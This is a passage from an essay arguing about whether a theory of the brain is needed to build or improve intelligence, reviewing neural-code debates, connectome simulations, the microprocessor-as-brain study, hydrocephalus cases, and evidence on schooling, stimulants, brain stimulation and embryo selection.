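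Horgan was answering people who counted spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, to predict when computers would overtake the brain. If a brain has a quadrillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) and each handles about 10 spikes a second, it performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. Horgan agreed that supercomputers would soon be that fast, and some were by 2016, when he published an update, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, in Scientific American. But he thought speed would be of little use without knowing the neural code, the rules that turn spikes and other brain processes into perceptions, memories and intentions.

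Researchers have proposed many candidates for this code. In a rate code, only the number of spikes matters, so the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing because each has three spikes. In a temporal code, timing matters too, so the two sequences can mean different things. Six time slots allow only seven messages in a rate code, from no spikes to six, but 2⁶, or 64, in a temporal code. Other proposals involve large groups of neurons that fire in step. By contrast, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried found single neurons in epileptic patients that responded to pictures of one person, such as Bill Clinton. Koch suspected that there might be no universal code, because brains seem to develop new codes as needed.

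Koch still expected success. When Horgan asked in *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity* whether scientists would ever crack the code and learn to read minds, Koch replied, "Of course." He pointed out that researchers could already tell what sort of video a person was watching from blood flow in the visual part of the person's brain. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a program can learn to match blood flow to videos without anyone knowing how neurons represent a face.

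The neurobiologist Steven Rose imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. He argued that even this complete recording could not reveal what he feels, because his response depends on his whole life, including a childhood incident in which a bus nearly ran him over. Interpreting the recording would require knowing his entire neural and hormonal history and the experiences that went with it. Horgan concluded that each individual psyche is irreducible and too complicated to transfer to another medium.

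That conclusion doesn't follow. The near miss affects Rose today only through the traces it left in him, so a sufficiently exact copy of his present brain would include its effects. Rose may be right about reading minds, but making the copy wouldn't require anyone to interpret those effects.

### The complexity brake

In an October 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a Singularity by about 2045. They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that writing smarter software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from their article and from Kurzweil's reply.

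Allen and Greaves did not expect this understanding to arrive on schedule. In extracts reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they say that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They also thought that major discoveries, such as neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganize itself), come irregularly.

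But they were arguing about the pace of progress, not claiming that the brain is beyond understanding. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the growth in complexity will eventually end, because the brain is "a finite set of neurons and operates according to physical principles". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* points out that their argument lacks numbers even as a forecast. If progress is slow and there is a long way to go, that doesn't show whether scientists will get there before a particular date.

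Kurzweil replied that unpredictable events can add up to a predictable trend. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas as a whole precisely. The comparison fits the price of computing, which depends on thousands of small improvements, but it fits brain science less well if understanding the brain depends on a few large discoveries that have little in common.

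Kurzweil had a better argument about how much there is to understand. It takes about 37 bits to identify one neuron among 100 billion, so a list of where each of the brain's 100 trillion connections leads would fill roughly 460 trillion bytes. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes Kurzweil's estimate that they can be compressed to about 50 million. The genome therefore can't list the connections and must instead contain much shorter rules for growing them. Kurzweil inferred that the brain repeats the same patterns many times, including about a billion pattern recognizers in the cortex, its outer layer.

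This shows that the inherited part of the design is fairly compact, though it needs a living cell to read it. The design may still be hard to work out. The proof about Dr. Ingenia, for example, relied on a problem in which a short program exists but nobody can find it quickly. An adult brain also contains what its owner has learned. Kurzweil acknowledged this and added that AI systems can learn too. He and his critic, the biologist P. Z. Myers, agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone.

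Kurzweil accepted that engineers would need to know in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, went further and argued that no understanding is necessary, because scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument in an article covered by Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They say that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, since one also has to know how the parts work together.

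### Can one mind understand another?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, argued in a 2011 blog post that no human mind can fully understand even one other human mind, for reasons of information theory. He did not spell out the reasons, but his argument is probably that a complete description of one brain would take up all the information another brain can hold, leaving no room for anything else.

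This is a good argument that no one could memorize a brain, but understanding something usually doesn't require knowing everything about it. No engineer could recite the position of every rivet in an airliner. Aircraft companies can still build airliners because they divide the knowledge among thousands of people and keep most of it in documents. Besides, building an intelligent machine requires knowing how intelligence works in general, which may take far less information than describing one person.

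Szabo's other argument, which he developed from one by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, is harder to answer. Engineers build computers in layers so that other people can understand the design. A programmer can ignore the voltages in the chip, and someone imitating the computer can copy its instructions without copying its transistors. The brain evolved without any need to be understood, so it may have no clean layer that can be copied without the details beneath it, and an accurate imitation might have to include an unmanageable amount of chemistry.

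The brain has some regularities that would help someone trying to copy it. Horgan notes that spikes are remarkably uniform, each about a tenth of a volt and a thousandth of a second long, and that they don't fade even along a metre-long fibre. People also go on thinking with a slight fever or after a cup of coffee, though both alter the chemistry of the whole brain. A copy could therefore get many details wrong and still think. Finding out which details those are will take experiments.

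Michael Denton, a biochemist and another of Kurzweil's critics in the 2002 book *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, thought the problem affects all living things. The parts of a machine have the same properties inside and outside it, so people can understand and design them one at a time. In an organism, Denton argued, the parts shape one another, and people can't understand any of them apart from the whole. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite shape, and the position of each amino acid depends on many of the others.

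Denton was right that the parts of a protein depend on one another, but people have still been able to predict the shape of the whole. In 2020, AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It had learned from a large collection of known structures, and nobody had to give it a rule for what each amino acid contributes.

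### Not yet, and never

All these critics say that people don't understand the brain, but few of them give an argument that people never will. The philosopher Colin McGinn gives one about consciousness. His view is a form of mysterianism, which holds that human minds can't understand how brains give rise to consciousness.

McGinn set out the argument in the journal *Mind* in 1989. He is a materialist in the sense that he thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, with nothing miraculous involved. But he argues that we can't discover this property by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows us our experiences but not their basis in the brain. When we observe the brain, we find only things in space, such as cells and currents, and never an experience. McGinn adds that scientists who reason from such observations will only ever need more properties of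 the same kind to explain them.

Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't apply to intelligence defined as what a system can do. An observer can see from outside whether a system solves a problem, and a theory of how a brain solves it need not mention experience. Similarly, one contributor to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008) was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the neural code within a few decades but expected the mind-body problem to remain. Quantum mechanics also leaves deep puzzles unsolved, yet physicists use it to predict and control matter with great precision.

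Some writers extend mysterianism to other hard problems. The linguist Noam Chomsky observes that a mouse will never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, and that human minds presumably have limits of their own. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether intelligence lies beyond those limits. The comparison is also awkward support for denying the possibility assumption, because it depends on one kind of mind being able to grasp what another can't. McGinn likewise treats the limit as a feature of human minds that differently built minds might lack.

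### What the brain maps contain

The standard test of whether a map is enough is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published a map of its nervous system, traced from electron microscope pictures of sliced worms. The map contains 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses and about 600 direct electrical junctions. Such maps are called connectomes.

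Decades later, nobody had used the map to build a simulated worm that does everything a real one does. One of the most detailed attempts, which researchers in Beijing published in December 2024, includes 136 of the 302 neurons and a simulated body that wriggles towards food. The map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one neuron affects another or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the other.

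In a 2023 experiment at Princeton University, researchers used light to activate worm neurons one at a time while watching the others, and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from what the wiring alone would predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without passing through a synapse. This supports Rose's suspicion that spikes and synapses don't fully explain how the brain works, and Allen and Greaves's point about the bird.

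Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues used this map to build a simulation with very crude model neurons, which add up their inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to those that extend the fly's mouthparts. The researchers tested many of the simulation's predictions on living flies, and most were correct.

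Another team modelled the fly's visual system. They took the connections from earlier maps of parts of that system, then used machine learning to estimate the unknown connection strengths by training the network to detect motion. The activity of the simulated neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Cannon's claim therefore holds up fairly well for some circuits, where a map, a rough idea of how neurons work and a task to train on can largely substitute for a theory. Neither model reproduces all of a fly's behaviour, which includes learning, sleep and courtship.

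Mammal brains are much harder to map. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the cells' activity with their connections. The raw data came to about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping one at the same resolution would produce roughly two million petabytes.

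The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviews progress since Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008. It divides the job into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building models that combine the two. Emulation of small brains is limited mainly by a lack of recordings rather than computing power. In the worm, too, mapping the wiring has been easier than recording what the neurons do.

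### A microchip as a test of neuroscience

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether recording everything that happens in a system would be enough to understand it. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari computers. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and made a simulation accurate enough to play old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment, while no neuroscientist can record a brain that completely.

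They treated the transistors as neurons and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the animal's behaviour. First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neurologist studies the effects of brain injuries. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were essential for only one game. These perform simple steps, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

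Other standard methods gave equally misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular sights, although the transistors' function was not to control brightness. Signals averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves. Jonas and Kording found plenty of structure in the data, but their analyses did not reveal how the chip works, with its separate parts for fetching instructions, storing numbers and doing arithmetic.

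Brains differ from microchips, and methods that fail on one may do better on the other. Brains usually cope well with the loss of a single neuron, for example, whereas nearly half of the chip's transistors were indispensable. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that enough data will produce understanding by itself, and it supports Allen and Greaves on that point.

The chip study also counts against the stronger claim that brains can't be understood. Neuroscientists' methods failed on a chip that people designed and fully understand, so their failure on the brain is weak evidence that nobody could understand it. The enthusiasts had already copied the chip without any of these methods. They had to know how a transistor works and how the transistors connect, but not what any particular transistor was for.

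### Pasteur and the student with "virtually no brain"

Dembski cites medical cases of people whose minds worked well despite brain damage. In the First Things essay, he says that Louis Pasteur had a flourishing scientific career after a "cerebral accident", and that an autopsy found that half of his brain had atrophied. Dembski asks how this is possible if the mind and the brain are the same thing.

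He gives no source for the examination. Pasteur did have a stroke in 1868 and later developed a rabies vaccine, but the stroke weakened the left side of his body, which suggests damage to the right half of the brain. In most people, language depends mainly on the left half. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to speak and attend school. Pasteur's career is consistent with this evidence, and explaining it doesn't require a nonphysical mind.

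The other case comes from "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Roger Lewin's 1980 article in *Science* about the work of John Lorber, a Sheffield University specialist in hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up in the cavities of the brain and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. Lorber described a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who had "virtually no brain". The student's scan showed about a millimetre of tissue between the cavities and the surface, compared with the normal 4.5 centimetres.

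The comparison makes the loss of neurons look greater than it was. Most of the normal 4.5 centimetres consists of fibres and deeper structures, while the cortex is only two to four millimetres thick. The measurement also leaves out the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Scanners of the 1970s were too coarse to measure a one-millimetre layer reliably. Lorber told Lewin that he couldn't say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150, though he was sure it was far below normal. He never published a full study of the case that others could check.

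Later, less spectacular cases confirm that people can live surprisingly normal lives with severe hydrocephalus. In 2007, French doctors described in *The Lancet* a 44-year-old civil servant, married with two children, whose skull was mostly full of fluid. His IQ was 75. In 2019, researchers reported on a rat that had lived for two years with an extremely thin cortex. It could see, hear and move normally, and its spatial memory was as good as that of other rats its age. Its hippocampus, a structure important for memory, was still there, but the fluid had deformed it and pushed it towards the back of the skull. Brain tissue can evidently keep working after slow pressure has squeezed and displaced it.

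It is also hard to see how a soul would explain Lorber's results. In his most severe group, where fluid filled about 95% of the skull, half the patients had IQs above 100, but many of the others were severely disabled. Their disabilities would be hard to explain if minds didn't need brains.

If the student really did earn his degree with a tenth of the usual brain tissue, the case would challenge neuroscientists' theories about which parts of the brain do what. But it would weaken the objection to thinking machines, because a mathematician's mind would need far fewer neurons than Horgan counted, and an engineer who wanted to match it would have less to build.

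### Reasons to expect an explanation

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the claim that intelligence is too mysterious to build. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody understands intelligence well today, but argue that people could understand it in principle.

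Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of science to argue that people regularly mistake what is mysterious to them for something mysterious in itself. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought living things depended on a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces. Biologists have since explained heredity, digestion and much else without one.

Some claims that a thing can't be done have held up very well. Turing, for example, proved that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. The claims that failed, like Kelvin's, mostly rested on the lack of an explanation, and so do Horgan's and Kandel's remarks about the brain. This history is a good reason not to conclude that something will never be explained because it hasn't been yet, although it doesn't show how long an explanation will take.

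Their argument from regularity compares intelligence to fire. Fire behaves similarly wherever it occurs, even though no two logs burn alike and nobody can predict where each ember will fly, and that similarity was a clue that it had a common explanation. Intelligence is regular too. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas humans with much the same genes have made stone handaxes and designed nuclear reactors. Evolution could not have prepared the brain for reactors, so people must have some general ability that works on many problems.

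This is good evidence that there is something to find, and it fits Kurzweil's point that the genome is short. It doesn't guarantee that people can describe what they find in terms they can understand. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that large language models may have no description that is both complete and short, because the same behaviour can arise in a thousand places inside them for different reasons. Brains might also lack such a description.

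They reply in part that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains, so human minds have a structure that someone can know without simulating every neuron. They also mention patients with amnesia who repeat the same joke word for word, apparently because the same mental calculation runs each time. Both examples show that behaviour is orderly. But a mother's knowledge is mostly tacit, so she couldn't write it down as a program. She can predict a mind without being able to explain it, much as AlphaFold predicts protein structures without explaining how proteins fold.

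Yudkowsky and Soares put the most weight on the progress that scientists have already made. One example is the old advice to prefer simpler explanations. "My neighbour is a witch" sounds simpler than the equations of electromagnetism, so what does "simple" mean? The Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives a precise answer. It starts by giving each hypothesis a weight of about

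2⁻ᴸ

where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the hypothesis's predictions. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The equations fit into a short program that predicts the results of countless experiments. A program based on the witch would have to list what she does in each of them, so it would be enormously longer.

Solomonoff's formula explains one part of intelligence, but it describes an ideal rather than a method. No computer can calculate its weights in general, for reasons closely related to Turing's proof, and Szabo objected that even time-limited versions take exponentially long. A second example is Deep Blue, whose programmers could explain every line of its code. It proves that a machine can be superhuman at chess and still be fully understood. Nobody yet has a theory as practical as Deep Blue's code and as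 general as Solomonoff's formula.

### How much each route requires

AI Impacts divides Allen and Greaves's argument according to three routes to the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. How much people need to understand depends on the route.

To copy a brain, engineers need to know how its parts behave and what state they are in, but not how the parts produce thought. The enthusiasts who copied the 6502 chip knew the first two things, while researchers who study the worm C. elegans still lack much of both. To prove that copying can never work, a critic would have to show that some part of a neuron's behaviour matters to thinking and that nobody could ever measure or model it. If copying succeeded, engineers might get a greater-than-human mind by running the copy faster, even if the neural code were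 still unknown.

Improving a brain seems to require more, because one has to know which changes would help, and most random changes to a complicated organ do harm. But people can sometimes find an improvement by testing. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Experimenters can test drugs and training meant to raise mental ability in the same way, since they only have to measure whether people perform better. A large redesign, such as surgery to add a new ability to the cortex, would probably require a much better theory than anyone has today. Jonas and Kording could not have used their methods to work out how to make the chip twice as good.

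Building a machine that works differently from a brain requires the least knowledge of brains, and possibly none. The designers of Deep Blue did not need to know how Kasparov thought. Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake would slow this route too, because they expected programmers to need a theory of cognition before they could write the software. That premise fails if training can produce the software without such a theory. Our ignorance of the neural code would then be an obstacle only if every intelligent system had to use that code.

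## Experiments on improving human minds

Researchers have looked for ways to improve healthy minds by trying interventions and measuring the effects, much as doctors used aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. Their results are the most direct test of the objection that people understand minds too poorly to improve them fundamentally.

"Fundamentally" here means a lasting rise in general ability beyond the present human range. Temporary gains, such as those coffee can give, don't count, and neither does better performance on one task. Around 1980, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University trained a student for more than 200 hours until he could repeat back 79 digits, but he could still repeat only about six letters.

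General ability is broader than that. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, quoted in *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*, describes it as the ability to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas" and learn from experience. IQ tests measure it on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores followed the bell curve even at the extremes, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195. No test works at that level, but the figure gives some sense of how wide the human range is.

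If a treatment worked on the cleverest people alive, even a few points would take someone beyond the range, so it would not have to add 95 points to be fundamental. It therefore matters who benefits, as well as how much people gain on average.

### Schooling

The best-tested method is school. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but this is partly because clever children stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies of 615,812 people, all designed to separate this from the effect of schooling itself.

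Some of these studies compared adults who had similar test scores as children but then got different amounts of education. They found a gain of 1.2 IQ points per extra year. Others used changes in the law that forced some pupils to stay in school longer, and found a gain of 2.1 points. A third group compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling, and found a gain of 5.2 points. The average over all three designs was 3.4 points.

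Norway provided one of the best natural experiments on schooling and intelligence. Between 1955 and 1972 it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. The army tested young men at age 19, including those educated under both the old and new rules. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points in a sample of more than 100,000.

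The 5.2-point figure needs some caution because the children in those studies were about ten years old, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no research that followed them into adulthood. Part of the gain also came from tests of things that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on others. The gains from changes in the law look more durable, and showed no sign of fading in people tested as late as age 71.

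The estimate for higher education has since shrunk. A childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so if two children get the same score at ten and only one goes to university, that one was probably already a little cleverer than the score showed. A simple comparison would wrongly count this earlier difference as an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this in data on Britons born in 1970 and found a gain of only 0.4 points per year. The first two years seemed to help somewhat more than later ones. The correction doesn't affect the studies based on changes in the law. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, which uses genetic differences in place of random assignment, also supports a larger effect, about 2.4 points per year of education.

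It is less clear whether schooling raises general ability. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis used separate tests of particular skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* studied about 1,100 Scots who took tests at 11 and again at 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising the general ability that the tests measure in common.

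Nobody knows how the gains add up either, so it would be rash to multiply 3.4 points by thirty extra years of lectures and predict superhuman intelligence. The most intelligent people alive have mostly had a great deal of schooling already, so the present human range includes its effects.

### Stimulants

Students and office workers take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. The effects in healthy adults are small. Carl Roberts and colleagues at the University of Liverpool pooled the trials in 2020 and found an average benefit of about a fifth of a standard deviation for methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), less for modafinil, and none for dextroamphetamine. A fifth of a standard deviation would be three points on the IQ scale. However, the trials measured particular skills such as recall, and only while the drug was active.

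Most trials use simple laboratory tests. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which people try to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. For example, the limit might be 10 kilograms, and the items might be one of 6 kilograms worth $30 and two of 5 kilograms worth $24 each. Someone who starts with the item that has the best value per kilogram ends up with only $30, because nothing else then fits. The best choice is the other two items, worth $48 together. With a dozen items, people have to search systematically.

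Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 each attended four sessions, at least a week apart. At each session they took a single dose of one of the three drugs or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. They then tried eight knapsack problems, twice each. They worked harder on the drugs. With methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo, and they moved more items in and out of the bag. But they were no more likely to find the best solution, and the bags they settled on were worth slightly less. Their choices became more random, so each move achieved less on average.

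The averages also don't show how the drugs' effects differed between people. Those who made the most productive moves on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 review, gives a possible reason. These drugs act largely on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Both too little and too much dopamine can impair thinking, so raising it can make thinking worse in someone who already has about the right amount.

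A study of forty people taking single doses can't establish what stimulants do in general. But if the pattern holds, stimulants are a poor candidate for fundamentally improving human minds, because they would help least, or do harm, at the top of the range, where a gain would count.

### Currents and implants

Electrical stimulation of the brain has a similar record. The cheapest kind passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. In 2015 the psychologist Jared Horvath and his colleagues pooled the studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Other researchers have disputed how the team combined the results.

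Repeated sessions look more promising. In 2022 a team at Boston University reported on 150 people aged 65 to 88 who received rhythmic stimulation for 20 minutes a day, four days in a row. They remembered more words from a list, and the benefit lasted at least a month. Those with the poorest general mental performance at the start gained most. This is encouraging for older people with failing memories, but it doesn't show that stimulation can raise memory above that of the best young adults.

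Brain-computer interfaces record the activity of neurons and translate it into commands for a machine. By 2026 several companies, including Neuralink and Synchron, had tested them in people, most of whom were paralysed or unable to speak. In 2024 doctors at the University of California, Davis, published one of the most impressive results. Their patient had motor neurone disease and could no longer speak clearly. Using 256 electrodes in his brain, a computer turned his attempts at speech into text at roughly 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct.

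This is a transformation for him, but a healthy person talks at about 150 words a minute, so an engineer would find the same implant slower than speaking. Faster implants may come, but they would help only if the connection is what holds people back. The limit may instead be the brain itself. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether typing, solving a Rubik's cube or playing a video game.

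Some implants do act on thinking itself. In 2018 researchers recorded from the hippocampus in patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes there for medical reasons, then stimulated it with patterns like those recorded during successful recall. The patients' scores on memory tasks rose by about a third. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation too may have only repaired a deficit, and nobody has shown that it works in a healthy brain.

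### Choosing embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilization often have several embryos and can choose which to implant. A laboratory can read an embryo's genes from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score, the total of thousands of small genetic differences associated with higher or lower test scores.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how much parents could gain by implanting the embryo with the highest score. Compared with the average of the couple's embryos, the gain is about

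0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 for IQ), *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait, and *n* is the number of embryos. In 2019 the best score explained about 4% of the differences in IQ. They simulated embryos from the genomes of real adults and found a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos, a typical number, and 3 with ten.

Going from ten embryos to a thousand multiplies the gain by only √(ln 1000 / ln 10), or about 1.7. A better score helps more, since one that explained four times as much of the differences would double the gain.

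Scores have improved since then, and companies now sell the service. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that the American start-up Nucleus presented in September 2026. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings and says it explains about 19% of the differences in their test results. With ten embryos, the company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. But parents who don't use the test would not normally end up with the lowest. Compared with an average embryo, the expected gain is 7.2 points, close to the 7.6 that Karavani's formula gives for a score of that accuracy.

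Critics doubt that scores can be this good. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting from ten embryos would gain only about 6 points, even with an ideal score of the usual kind. *Embryo selection*, an earlier analysis by a writer more sympathetic to the idea, put the maximum gain from common genetic variants at 9 points.

A separate dispute concerns what parents can expect for one child. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already said in December 2025 that there was too little evidence to offer such tests to patients. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic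 embryo selection*, warns of false expectations and suggests that governments consider a ban.

A company could be right about the average gain and still mislead a couple about their own child. Karavani and colleagues considered a case where the score explains 15% of the differences in IQ and the parents are average. The chosen child's expected IQ is 106, but the likely range is 88 to 125, and there is about a one in four chance that it will be below 100. They also looked at real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Nobody has yet followed children chosen for IQ to see how they turn out.

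If every child gained seven IQ points, it would matter to a society, since about four times as many children would score above 145. But the same parents could have had each of those children by luck. By the same formula, even a perfect genetic score would add only about 14 to 16 points when choosing among ten embryos, if genes account for 60% to 80% of the differences in IQ.

Selecting embryos over several generations could raise IQ much further. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered making eggs and sperm from the best embryo's stem cells, combining them into new embryos, and repeating the process in the laboratory, without waiting for each generation to grow up. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round would add at most 65 IQ points after five rounds and 130 after ten. The upper limit for ten rounds would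 take an average family past 195. Scientists have bred mice from eggs and sperm made from stem cells, but no one has done this with humans.

This is a modern version of Good's "specially bred men and women", and farmers have shown that selection works for bodies. When Canadian researchers raised different strains of chicken on the same feed, a commercial strain from 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as one that breeders had left unselected since 1957. Nobody knows whether intelligence would respond as well. The scores come from people within the normal range, and gene variants that each help a little there might not keep helping when one person has nearly all of them. Selection could also have side effects, since fast-growing chickens tend to have bad legs and weak hearts.

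### Why evolution has not done it already

The chickens' legs illustrate a general worry about enhancement. If a change to the brain would be an improvement, why do people not have it already? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They take it seriously because no engineer can match the brain that evolution produced, and someone who alters it without knowing why it works the way it does will probably damage it. But they describe three kinds of good answer.

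One reason it might be possible to improve human minds is that the tradeoffs have changed since the brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. For ancestors who were often hungry, a slightly better brain may not have been worth the extra food. It would be for people with plenty to eat, so a drug that made the brain work better and burn more calories could be an improvement.

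Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't always what people value. Contraception reduces the number of descendants, but many people want it, and inventing it didn't require surpassing evolution at design. Increasing mathematical talent might not require that either, if people value the talent out of proportion to how much it helped their ancestors raise children.

Finally, evolution has limits. Cells can't make high-performance silicon chips, even if a chip in the head would have been useful. Evolution may also fail to make an improvement when the intermediate steps are harmful. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution may have been unable to eliminate the appendix gradually, but a surgeon can remove it in one step. Other useful changes are too recent to have reached everyone. For example, some adults can't digest milk, though they can now take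 a pill that lets them.

Bostrom and Sandberg thought that drugs for concentration were promising because ancestors who ignored their surroundings risked being killed by predators, a danger office workers rarely face. This is a plausible answer to the challenge, yet the volunteers who took stimulants in the knapsack experiment concentrated harder and did worse. A good answer removes one reason to expect failure, but only a trial can show that a treatment works. Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge this, and also allow that people may sometimes go ahead without an answer if long experience or animal tests suggest that a treatment is safe.

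There are partial answers to why evolution hasn't already made the variants that embryo selection would favour more common. Many helpful variants may not have had time to spread, and having more of them may once have had drawbacks that outweighed the benefits. One warning sign for embryo selection is that the genetic tendency towards higher IQ overlaps with the tendencies towards anorexia and autism, as Carmi Lab notes.

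The challenge fails as a general argument that human intelligence can't be improved. It would work only if evolution had produced the best possible brain, but the human brain had to run on scarce food and fit through a birth canal, so it is at most the best possible under those conditions.

### What would defeat the objection

Schools improved minds long before anyone knew about neurons, so ignorance of the brain doesn't rule out improvement. The narrower form of the objection still stands, because no method has yet taken anyone beyond the human range. Several of the gains are also largest for people who start out behind, as one would expect if the methods mostly correct deficits. But hardly anyone has tried to improve the most able people, and iterated selection, which in theory has the best chance of exceeding the human range, hasn't been tested in humans.

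A convincing trial would start with healthy adults who are already among the best at demanding intellectual work, and randomly assign them to the treatment or a realistic sham. Years later, both groups would attempt many kinds of problem that nobody had practised. Nearly all the participants would get nearly everything right on an ordinary IQ test, so the problems would have to include some that the best untreated people in the world can't solve. The objection would be refuted if the treated group did better than the best untreated people on most kinds of problem. One brilliant participant would not be enough, because some people are brilliant without treatment. For embryo selection, the trial would take at least twenty years because the participants would have to grow up.

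If every such trial failed, people would have good reason to think that the human brain can't be improved much. But the failures would be weak evidence about the limits of machines, because a treatment has to improve a working brain without damaging it, within the limits of a skull and a blood supply. The designer of a computer can add memory, use more power, start again from nothing, or use materials that evolution never had, such as silicon.

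## What has been built without a theory of intelligence

Believers in the Singularity and their critics long agreed that even someone designing an intelligent machine from scratch would first need a theory of intelligence. Allen and Greaves argued that smarter software would require one. An article in the magazine Skeptic put the critics' view this way: "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it."

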